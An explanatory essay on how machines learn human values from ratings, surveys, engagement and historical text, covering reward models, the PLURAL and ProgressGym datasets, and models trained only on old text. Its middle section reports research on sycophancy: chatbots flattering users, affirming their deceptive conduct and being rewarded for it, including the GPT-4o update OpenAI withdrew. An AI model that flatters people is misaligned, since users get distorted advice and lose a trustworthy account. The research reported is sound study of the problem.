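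Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, reject the claim that such a system is only descriptive. They argue that calling an action wrong means saying how people ought to behave, so a program that outputs moral verdicts is normative whatever its makers intend. They also argue that a model like Delphi can at best reproduce the views that the people who supplied its data held at the time. In the underlying datasets that reported who the annotators were, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and American. Some of the judgments were not moral ones, such as Delphi's output of "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice.

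Members of the public soon found stranger examples. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. It also gave visitors racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the website had a disclaimer.

Talat and colleagues are right about the wording of the output. "It's wrong" is a verdict that leaves out who made it and when, whereas "Most of the crowd workers we asked would call this wrong" describes what particular people think. Attribution would fix that part of the problem fairly easily, but it would not answer their deeper objection that ethics develops through argument and dissent, so an average of present opinion cannot replace it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports a similar criticism, that averaged judgments often reflect the majority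 or the status quo, which does not make them correct. But these objections have less force against a system that reports how opinion divides and leaves the verdict to its users.

Newer datasets try to separate beliefs about what ought to be from other beliefs before training begins. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They sorted its 59 groups of questions into three types:

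- Prescriptive questions are about how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should learn obedience.
- Descriptive questions are about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair.
- Primitive questions are about personal practice or basic faith, such as how often someone attends religious services.

Agarwal and colleagues kept only the prescriptive groups. Two of the researchers independently labeled all 59 groups and agreed on 47 (80%). They kept the 35 that either had called prescriptive and added six after a second look, for a total of 41. So even with professionally written survey questions, it is not always obvious which ones ask about an "ought".

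Language models then turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would not. The released dataset has about 500,000 of these dilemmas, based on 100 people from each of 20 countries. The models had instructions to take sides and argue strongly, so a person's mild agreement with a statement may have become a forceful defense of it in the training data.

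In five test countries, training a model on a country's data brought it 16% to 28% closer to an independent profile of that country's culture. Agarwal and colleagues also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare the trained model's replies with the original model's. These evaluators preferred the trained model with a probability of 0.66, though the result for Brazil alone was not significant. But they were asked which reply was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, a wording the researchers chose because the evaluators were not a representative sample. The evaluators were therefore reporting beliefs about other people's values. Deutchman and colleagues found that such beliefs depend partly on how common a behavior seems.

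Selecting for judgments about what people ought to do doesn't select for good values. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains arguments for those positions. Agarwal and colleagues included them deliberately and leave it to others to decide what to do with such values. PLURAL comes much closer than a behavior log to showing what people approved of at the time of the survey, but it doesn't show what they would approve of on reflection.

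### From pairwise choices to a reward

Developers of chatbots often ask for a simpler judgment. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a reward function, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

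If the scores are equal, raters pick each answer half the time. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the gap in scores is ln(70/30) = 0.85. If 70 of 100 also prefer B to C, the two gaps add up to 1.69, and the model predicts that 84% will prefer A to C. The model is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and β set to 1.

In practice most pairs get only a few ratings, often just one. Developers therefore train a neural network, called a reward model, to read a prompt and an answer and produce the score. They adjust it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of

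−ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

over all the pairs. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

The formula attributes every choice to the quality of the answers plus random error, so anything else that regularly affects raters ends up in the score. Suppose 100 raters compare an accurate answer with a flattering one that contains a mistake. The 30 who check the facts all pick the accurate answer. Of the 70 who are in a hurry and don't check, 56 pick the flattering one. The accurate answer gets 44 votes, so its score is lower by ln(56/44) = 0.24. The chatbot will learn to flatter, although every rater who checked preferred accuracy. The same thing happened with the invented hospital log, where a model that allowed only for random error treated forgetfulness as a dislike of washing.

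More careful raters would make fewer hasty judgments, but they could still lack the information they need. Someone without medical training who compares two answers about a drug can judge which is clearer or more confident, but may not be able to tell which is true. The Bradley–Terry model also cannot represent a split group. If 60 raters strongly prefer blunt answers and 40 strongly prefer gentle ones, the scores are the same as if all 100 leaned slightly toward bluntness.

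Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and there is good evidence that ratings encourage it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) analyzed existing human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

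OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Early tests had suggested that users liked the new version. Users' ratings may well have been sincere, but they recorded reactions to single answers, and users who saw the pattern over several days judged it differently.

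In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a study of personal advice, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models affirmed what users had done 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, the 1,604 participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. If developers train on such ratings, they will get more sycophantic answers.

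### Engagement and considered preference

Social media users also give feedback without being asked, by clicking, watching and replying. Platforms use this engagement to decide what to show next, assuming that people engage with what they want to see. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In the paper's model, the platform aims only to make users happy, but it can see only how long they stay.

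Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. After each item there is also a probability q that the reflective self still has something to gain. As long as it does, an item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing and still cost W, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. It follows that

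expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term comes from items the reflective self wanted and the second from items the user could not resist. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. The table shows the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Expected length, in items | Expected benefit |
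|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as users will accept | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Too tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform whose average session grows from 5 items to 10 can't tell from this whether users are getting twice as much out of it or nothing. If it keeps making its content more tempting, engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero as heavy users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when content is made more tempting in this way, the content with the highest engagement always gives the user zero benefit.

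Tempting content can still be good for people. If v rises from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1, the benefit climbs from 5 to about 6.5 before it starts to fall. So Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend ignoring engagement, but a platform needs information from outside the session to find out what kind of content it has. They also treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, the same kind of normative assumption that Evans and colleagues made about Alice and the doughnuts.

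One source of outside information is a survey. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets from the personalized feed of each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

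Overall, readers liked the algorithm's selection better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they liked it less, by 0.18. Both differences are small. Twitter's own tests, however, had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so on politics the time they spent didn't match what they said they wanted. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and readers felt worse about the other side after seeing them.

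Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Choosing tweets by people's stated preferences instead of their clicks therefore made the feed calmer but no fairer to their opponents. The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might do better.

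A later study suggests that some kinds of engagement are better evidence of endorsement than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. In a replication, the correlation with the values the algorithm promoted was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

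The posts that users shared or liked mostly fit their stated values. Replies fit much less well, and the correlation for Democrats was slightly negative (−0.07). People often reply in order to disagree. In Hart's terms such a reply is a protest, and a learner should count it as evidence against the post. X's published code instead counted replies in a post's favor, giving a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This may explain why the feed departs from people's values, but Epstein and colleagues did not test the cause. Only about 7% of the 961 acts of engagement they recorded were replies, so the figures for replies are based on about 65 cases.

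### Letting people reconsider

Surveys show that what people say they want and what they do can differ, but not which of the two they would give up. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, designed an experiment to find out. It used six rules of rational choice that economists take for granted and that people often break. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The experiment had three stages:

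1. Participants decided which rules they wanted to follow. If they accepted transitivity, and then chose A over B and B over C, the computer could choose A over C for them, with real money at stake.
2. They made a series of choices between lotteries, which the researchers had designed to tempt them into breaking the rules.
3. They saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do some of both, or leave everything as it was.

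Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time. To check that they were not just agreeing with anything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as preferring C to A in the example above. Participants accepted those only about 10% of the time. Yet the people who had accepted a rule went on to break it about as often as those who had not.

When participants saw that their choices conflicted with the rule, they changed the choices in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choices in the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. In just over a third of cases, participants kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Those cases show that someone can endorse a general principle and a particular exception at once without settling which matters more.

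The averages hide large differences between the rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data one rule at a time and found only two of the six rules for which people revised their choices more often than they did for the rule's reverse. One is transitivity, and the other requires someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, beef and pasta to still pick fish when the pasta runs out. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the menu rule, with smaller effects.

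There was no good evidence that people saw their violations of the other four rules as mistakes. Bayle and colleagues suspect that some of these rules are too complicated for people to notice the conflict even when it is in front of them. Or people may understand the rules and disagree with them, in which case a learner that treated every violation of an accepted rule as a mistake would be wrong.

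It is also hard to show people a conflict without hinting at how to resolve it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that all experiments of this type involve some "education" or "preaching". In a shorter online version, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rule. They may have had more real mistakes to correct, or been more willing to go along with whatever looked official. Bernheim and Rangel objected that a reconsidered choice is still a choice made under its own particular conditions.

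Still, the method could provide what the invented hospital's log lacks. The hospital could ask staff whether they accept the rule of washing before every contact, then show them the 60 contacts where they didn't wash. They could call each skip a lapse, propose an exception to the rule, or leave it unexplained. If they called 55 of them lapses and said the other five involved a patient whose heart had stopped, a learner would have an estimate of how often staff forget and a better version of the rule. But it would have to trust the staff's answers, and they have an obvious reason to describe a deliberate skip as a lapse.

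### Cheap talk, social pressure and influence

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and don't commit them to anything. Saying in a survey that staff should always wash their hands is cheap talk, because nobody then has to do it. The Dutch medical staff seem to have overestimated how often they washed, and the counters on the dispensers made it possible to check that, but there is no comparable measure of what people approve of.

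Nielsen and Rehbeck dealt with this by attaching money to the rules people accepted. A hospital could similarly ask staff to give up part of a training budget to pay for reminder badges. Agreeing to that is stronger evidence of what someone endorses than ticking a box. But a choice that involves a sacrifice is not always a better guide than one that doesn't. The users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model give up time they would rather have spent elsewhere to long sessions, and a survey answer would describe their wishes better.

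People also adjust their answers to whoever is listening. Interviewers for the Integrated Values Survey generally meet respondents face to face, and some people who think bribery is acceptable will not say so to a stranger. Anonymous forms reduce this pressure, and so does randomized response, in which each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" on heads and answers truthfully on tails. Suppose a hospital asks 100 nurses this way whether they think the washing rule is too strict, and 60 say "yes". About 50 of those answers come from the coin, which leaves 10 from the roughly 50 nurses who answered truthfully. So about 20% of the staff think the rule is too strict, but nobody can tell which ones. The estimate is rough with so few people, and it assumes they follow the instructions.

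The system that asks for a judgment may also influence it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. If the model had then asked whether they approved of their own behavior, it would have helped shape the opinion it was collecting. A chatbot rewarded for approval can get it by giving better answers or by making people easier to please, and the ratings look the same either way.

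Designers can reduce this risk by asking people for their views before they use the system, or by comparing users' views with those of people who have not used it. Such comparisons are less reliable when the system has also influenced the baseline. Milli and colleagues used recent tweets from the accounts people followed as their neutral baseline, but they point out that Twitter's algorithm also influences whom people follow.

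## Historical records and values that later changed

Designers cannot question people who have died, so for earlier periods they depend on what those people wrote and decided. Correcting such a record for lapses such as forgetfulness, haste and temptation does not bring it up to date. In 2001, a Gallup poll found that 53% of Americans thought gay or lesbian relations morally wrong and 40% thought them acceptable. By May 2026, 33% thought them wrong and 62% acceptable (Gallup, 2026). The people who answered in 2001 were presumably sincere, so correcting their answers for lapses would still leave a view that most Americans no longer hold.

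### Condemned, approved and disputed conduct

The passage of time matters more for some kinds of conduct than for others. The American figures in this table come from Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

| Conduct | Example | What a learner gets by removing lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned then and now | Extramarital affairs, which have stayed near the bottom of Gallup's list of acceptable behaviors since the early 2000s | A norm that most people still hold |
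| Approved then, rejected now | Slavery, which laws and many respected writers once supported | A norm that almost everyone now rejects |
| Still disputed | Abortion, which 49% of Americans call morally acceptable and 41% call wrong | The view of whoever produced the record |

People approved of some past practices because they were mistaken about facts. In the 1840s, doctors in Vienna went from autopsies to deliveries without washing their hands, and many rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that washing saved mothers' lives. Because the doctors wanted their patients to live, a learner that allows for false beliefs, like the one Evans and colleagues built, could infer that they would have washed their hands if they had understood infection. This inference works less well for slavery. Slaveholders had false beliefs about race, but they could see that the people they enslaved suffered and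 tried to escape, and many defended slavery anyway.

Whether a practice was approved at the time also depends on whose approval counts. Enslaved people condemned slavery all along, but they left far fewer books and wrote none of the laws. A learner that weights opinions by the amount of surviving text would barely count theirs.

### Old decisions as training labels

Developers often train a system on past decisions as if each one were right, but a decision reflects only what the decision-maker was measuring. Suppose a hospital uses decades of hiring files to train a program that chooses nurses, and its managers once turned away married women. The program learns from those rejections that marriage makes a nurse unsuitable. Nothing in the files contradicts this, because they show only how the nurses who were hired performed.

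The best-known real case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. These patients got specially trained nurses and more primary-care visits. The program's designers wanted to find the sickest people, but they trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. Spending was a common stand-in for medical need, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

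Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, largely because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and at that score Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%.

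The program predicted costs equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against its labels would not have exposed the problem. The bills recorded what health systems did, not anybody's judgment that Black patients needed less care, and they omitted the illnesses of people who never saw a doctor.

According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical center and later developed a fairer and more accurate version. Other researchers have since used the case to test remedies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares possible labels, such as total costs and active chronic conditions, before anyone trains a full model. The method identified the biased label with only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. But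 it can only choose among recorded labels, and a count of chronic conditions also misses undiagnosed illnesses.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study which facts about patients a score should include. More facts do not always help when the label is wrong. For example, distance from a hospital might predict spending but not illness. Adding it would then make the score better at predicting spending and worse at finding sick people.

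### ProgressGym

Chatbots learn from old text as well as old decisions. Their training data includes Victorian advertisements and medieval Persian poetry, as Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* points out. A learner that knows when texts were written can try to work out how values changed.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests, because they worry about "value lock-in", in which AI systems trained on today's opinions repeat them to so many people that today's moral mistakes become permanent. A chatbot trained in 1750 might have made acceptance of slavery permanent in this way. They want AI systems to learn how values change and to leave room for further change.

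Qiu and colleagues' corpus is 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English. Legal texts make up more than two-thirds of it, calculated from the number of documents from each source and their average length. Most of the rest comes from Early English Books Online and the Internet Archive. Qiu and colleagues warn that the mix of sources changes over time, so an apparent change in values may partly reflect a change in the kinds of documents included.

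For each of the nine centuries, the researchers continued training two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on that century's text, producing 18 models to stand in for people of those periods. They then taught each model to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples chosen to be timeless and free of moral opinions. When asked how God relates to the king, the 13th-century model answered that the king is accountable to God, while the 21st-century model said it depends on the culture and religion.

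To compare values, Qiu and colleagues put 5,104 questions to a model and condensed its answers into 19 numbers. They measured how close two models were by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. The framework sets three tasks, each of which moves forward one century at a time:

- **PG-Follow.** An algorithm receives the current century's preferences and adjusts an AI model to match them. A perfect score is 8.
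- **PG-Predict.** The algorithm receives the same information, but the AI model earns more for resembling later centuries. A perfect score is 45.
- **PG-Coevolve.** The stand-in for humanity also learns from the AI model's answers, so the AI can speed up or hold back moral change. The score depends on how closely the simulated humans come to resemble later centuries, and a perfect score is again 45.

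Qiu and colleagues tried two families of algorithm. "Lifelong" algorithms retrain the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. "Extrapolative" algorithms forecast future preferences and train the AI on the forecast. They score each pair of answers +1 if a century's model preferred the first answer and −1 if it preferred the second, then extend the series. If the first answer lost in the 19th century and won in the 20th, a straight line through −1 and +1 reaches +3 in the 21st, so the algorithm includes the preference for the first answer three times in its training data.

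A second version fits a curve through three centuries and looks two centuries ahead. Its forecast is

6 × (latest) − 8 × (one century earlier) + 3 × (two centuries earlier).

Forecasting this way can give strange results. If an answer lost in the 18th century and won in both the 19th and the 20th, the forecast is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5, so the algorithm would train the AI to strongly prefer the answer that people abandoned two centuries earlier.

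The table gives the scores for versions that built on the previous century's AI model and used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

| Algorithm | PG-Follow (of 8) | PG-Predict (of 45) | PG-Coevolve (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

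Even on the prediction task, following current values scored higher than both forecasts. When reinforcement learning from human feedback replaced DPO, the curve forecast scored highest on that task, but its 29.49 was still below every DPO score in the table. Some forecasting runs damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions.

Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their models of each century have only a limited ability to reflect historical values. The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers to some basic moral questions. An AI model that barely changed might also score well, and the results include no such model for comparison.

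### Models trained only on old text

One reason for that weakness may be that *ProgressGym* made its 13th-century model by training Llama 3 further, and Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model, similarly says that another fine-tuned modern model has no real cutoff date.

Since 2025, several groups have trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues used 54 billion tokens (word fragments) from before 1913 in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a model trained the same way on Polish text up to 1918, as well as Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. One of the largest is Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*).

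*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie's moral judgments with those of GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, on 12 topics from old opinion surveys. The models completed sentences such as "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is", which Talkie finished with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage." The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 topics, but Yakura and colleagues had deliberately chosen contested ones.

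That shows the date of the training text makes a large difference, but it doesn't show that Talkie's verdicts match what people thought in 1930. Eight of the topics came from early Gallup polls, and Talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Coin flips would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The polls are also a poor check because they were taken after Talkie's cutoff, some of them decades later. Yakura and colleagues describe the model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, which overrepresents the literate and well connected, and not as a sample of the population.

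People in the same period also disagreed with each other. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 test questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and most of the questions specify who is supposed to be answering. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A British colonial commission credited Macaulay in 1882, but the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians themselves had led the way. A model that gave a single "view of the time" would have to leave out one of these answers.

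Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to authentic and false answers, and Talkie did best. On questions that called for a passage in a particular voice, it ranked the authentic answer first 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a model of the same size trained on the modern web. But when the models wrote the passages themselves, Talkie scored 32.9 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, on a scale where authentic passages average 90.

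Underwood and colleagues found that the best recent models still exaggerate the differences between the past and the present, for example by making female characters too pious. A designer who asked a modern chatbot what Victorians approved of might therefore overestimate how much values have changed since.

### Several forecasts from one series

Even when the past figures are accurate, a forecast depends heavily on the rule used to extend them. Gallup found that 44% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2006, 60% in 2016 and 62% in 2026. Here are three forecasts for 2036.

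| Rule | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the average change since 2006 | 62 + (62 − 44)/2 | 71% |
| Continue the change since 2016 | 62 + (62 − 60) | 64% |
| Continue the slowdown | 62 + (2 − 14) | 50% |

The third rule fits a curve through all three figures. The gain fell by 14 points, from 16 in the first decade to 2 in the second, so the rule subtracts another 14 and forecasts a loss of 12 points, to 50%. This forecast is very sensitive to error. If the true figure for 2016 had been 55% instead of 60%, the forecast would be 65%. Gallup's margin of error for the 2026 figure is five points, and Gallup worded the question slightly differently in 2006.

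In the yearly figures, acceptance rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022. Someone who extended that rise in a straight line in 2022 would have forecast 77% for 2026, which was 15 points too high, and 100% by about 2042.

Knowing who changed their minds helps explain the error but isn't enough to predict how opinion will change next. Since 2022, acceptance of gay or lesbian relations has fallen by 21 points among Republicans, to 35%, and has barely changed among Democrats, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Yet 81% of adults under 35 accept such relations, compared with 48% of those 55 and over. Overall acceptance should rise if young adults keep their views as they age, but it could fall further if Republican acceptance keeps falling.

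### Whether later values are better

The case for projecting moral change begins with changes that almost nobody would reverse, such as the abolition of slavery and the end of many cruel punishments. These changes also seem to follow a pattern. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* that people have gradually extended moral concern from family and tribe to nation and then to humanity, partly through reasoning. Someone who gives reasons why others should respect their interests will find it hard to explain why the same reasons do not protect a stranger. If Singer is right, a learner could project the pattern further, perhaps to animals.

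But a trend cannot show by itself that values improved. People judge the past by the values they hold now, so any changes that led to those values will look like progress. *ProgressGym* has this problem because two of its three tasks reward resemblance to later centuries, although Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. By that standard, Pennsylvania's decision in 1838 to deny Black men the vote would count as progress over its 1790 constitution, under which some of them had voted.

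People also don't agree that values have improved. More than half of the 240 participants in Yakura and colleagues' experiment said, before talking to any model, that people value kindness and honesty less today than a century ago. Among those who then talked to Talkie, the share fell from 61% to 41%. Recent changes in American opinion are also hard to sort into progress and decline. In 2026, Gallup recorded its lowest acceptance yet of the death penalty, medical testing on animals, birth control and changing one's gender. Many people would welcome some of these declines and regret others, but they would disagree about which.

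One reply is to judge a change by how it came about instead of by its date. A change is more likely to be an improvement if it followed from better information or from hearing the people it affected. Abolition passes this test fairly well, since the testimony of people who had escaped slavery helped to persuade others. The Pennsylvania vote fails it, because the convention that took away Black men's votes had no Black members. This is a better argument than the trend alone, although the test is itself a normative assumption. It also lets a designer examine the reasons for a change instead of extrapolating from past changes.

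Extrapolation also cannot produce a new moral idea. Qiu and colleagues concede that it can only strengthen or weaken ideas already in the data, and that new concepts seem to be a major source of moral progress. They suggest that AI systems might instead help people reason about moral philosophy.

Acting on a forecast could also make it come true. If a widely used chatbot argued for the values its designers expected people to hold in 2100, some users would adopt them, and the forecast would look accurate whether or not the values were good. Designers can reduce the risk of lock-in without forecasting by regularly asking people for new judgments and retraining on them, much as *ProgressGym*'s lifelong algorithms do. The machine would still reproduce the mistakes of each period, but it would be less likely to keep them after people had changed their minds.

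## Marking training data as endorsed, rejected or only observed

Old conduct stays in a model's training data even after people give fresh judgments. A developer who knows that people have rejected some of that conduct can delete it, or keep it and attach a status mark, a tag that shows whether an item is endorsed, rejected or only observed. Deletion makes a model less likely to copy the conduct, but it may also make the model worse at recognizing it. A model trained only on the 40 contacts in the invented hospital log where staff washed would have no examples of a skipped wash, and might miss one when a supervisor asked it to check the ward's records.

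### Keeping rejected conduct in the data

There is some evidence that training a model on bad examples makes it easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with about a billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). All the models learned from the same clean web text, but for some, up to 25% of the training data came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The researchers then scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100 on two collections of prompts, with and without "steering", which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text.

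| Steering | Training data | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Error in predicting ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | Clean | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% 4chan | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | Clean | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% 4chan | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | Clean | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
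| Strong | 10% 4chan | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it was less toxic at every strength, though it lost more general ability under medium and strong steering. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, which reduced general ability by about the same amount. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the other test (14.3 against 13.3). Raising the share of 4chan data above 10% reduced the benefit.

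Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can remove it with less damage to everything else. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity separated toxic from harmless text better when the training data included 4chan, but only by about one percentage point on average.

The 4chan posts were not labeled, so these results support keeping bad examples but provide little evidence about labeling them. Li and colleagues also tested two models whose training text had a toxicity label on each sentence. When prompted with a "non-toxic" label, these models scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, about half the clean model's 41.4. On the other test they scored 28.3 and 30.1, only slightly better than the clean model's 31.2. All these results come from one kind of bad content and from models far smaller than current ones.

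### Control tokens

A developer can add special tokens to a language model's vocabulary to serve as marks. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this with a method called conditional training:

1. A scoring program rates every sentence, or every line of computer code.
2. The developer puts a "good" token before each segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest.
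3. The model trains on everything, learning to predict each token from those before it.
4. When the model is in use, the developer starts its output with the "good" token.

The model thus learns what both kinds of text look like, but its users get the kind that follows "good". Korbak and colleagues tried this on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as phone numbers, and following a style guide for the programming language Python. Their models had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. On the first task, the models' text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 under standard training.

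They also tried filtering, discarding low-scoring documents and training repeatedly on the rest. Filtering came first or second at avoiding unwanted text on every task, and it beat control tokens on Python style. But on the personal-information and Python tasks, it reduced general ability more than any other method, measured by how closely a model's predictions matched those of the much larger GPT-3. On a separate test of solving programming problems, however, filtering did at least as well as control tokens. The case for marking over filtering is therefore good for ordinary text and weaker for code.

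Marking worked better from the start of training than as a late correction. On personal information, models trained with marks throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for the best models that received feedback only in the second half of training. Every method's scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of increasingly hostile prompts, so neither approach made a model safe against a determined attacker.

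A "good" token records the rating given by the scorer. For toxicity, the scorer was Detoxify, a classifier trained on comments that people had labeled. Detoxify also scored the finished models, so part of the improvement may come from text that Detoxify wrongly rates as harmless.

Developers can also penalize a model for predicting rejected text. Korbak and colleagues tested one such method, unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of each token in a low-scoring segment. It greatly reduced toxicity but helped only slightly on the other two tasks. A penalized model can also still learn from the rejected text. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) included passwords only in examples that trained a small model not to produce them. Afterwards, the model guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance. Roger designed the training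 setup to produce this effect, so it may be rare in practice, but it is a reason to keep real secrets out of the rejected examples.

### Demonstrations labeled as failures

Inverse reinforcement learning can use status marks too. If somebody has labeled each recorded sequence of actions a success or a failure, the learner can look for a reward function that gives successes high scores and failures low ones.

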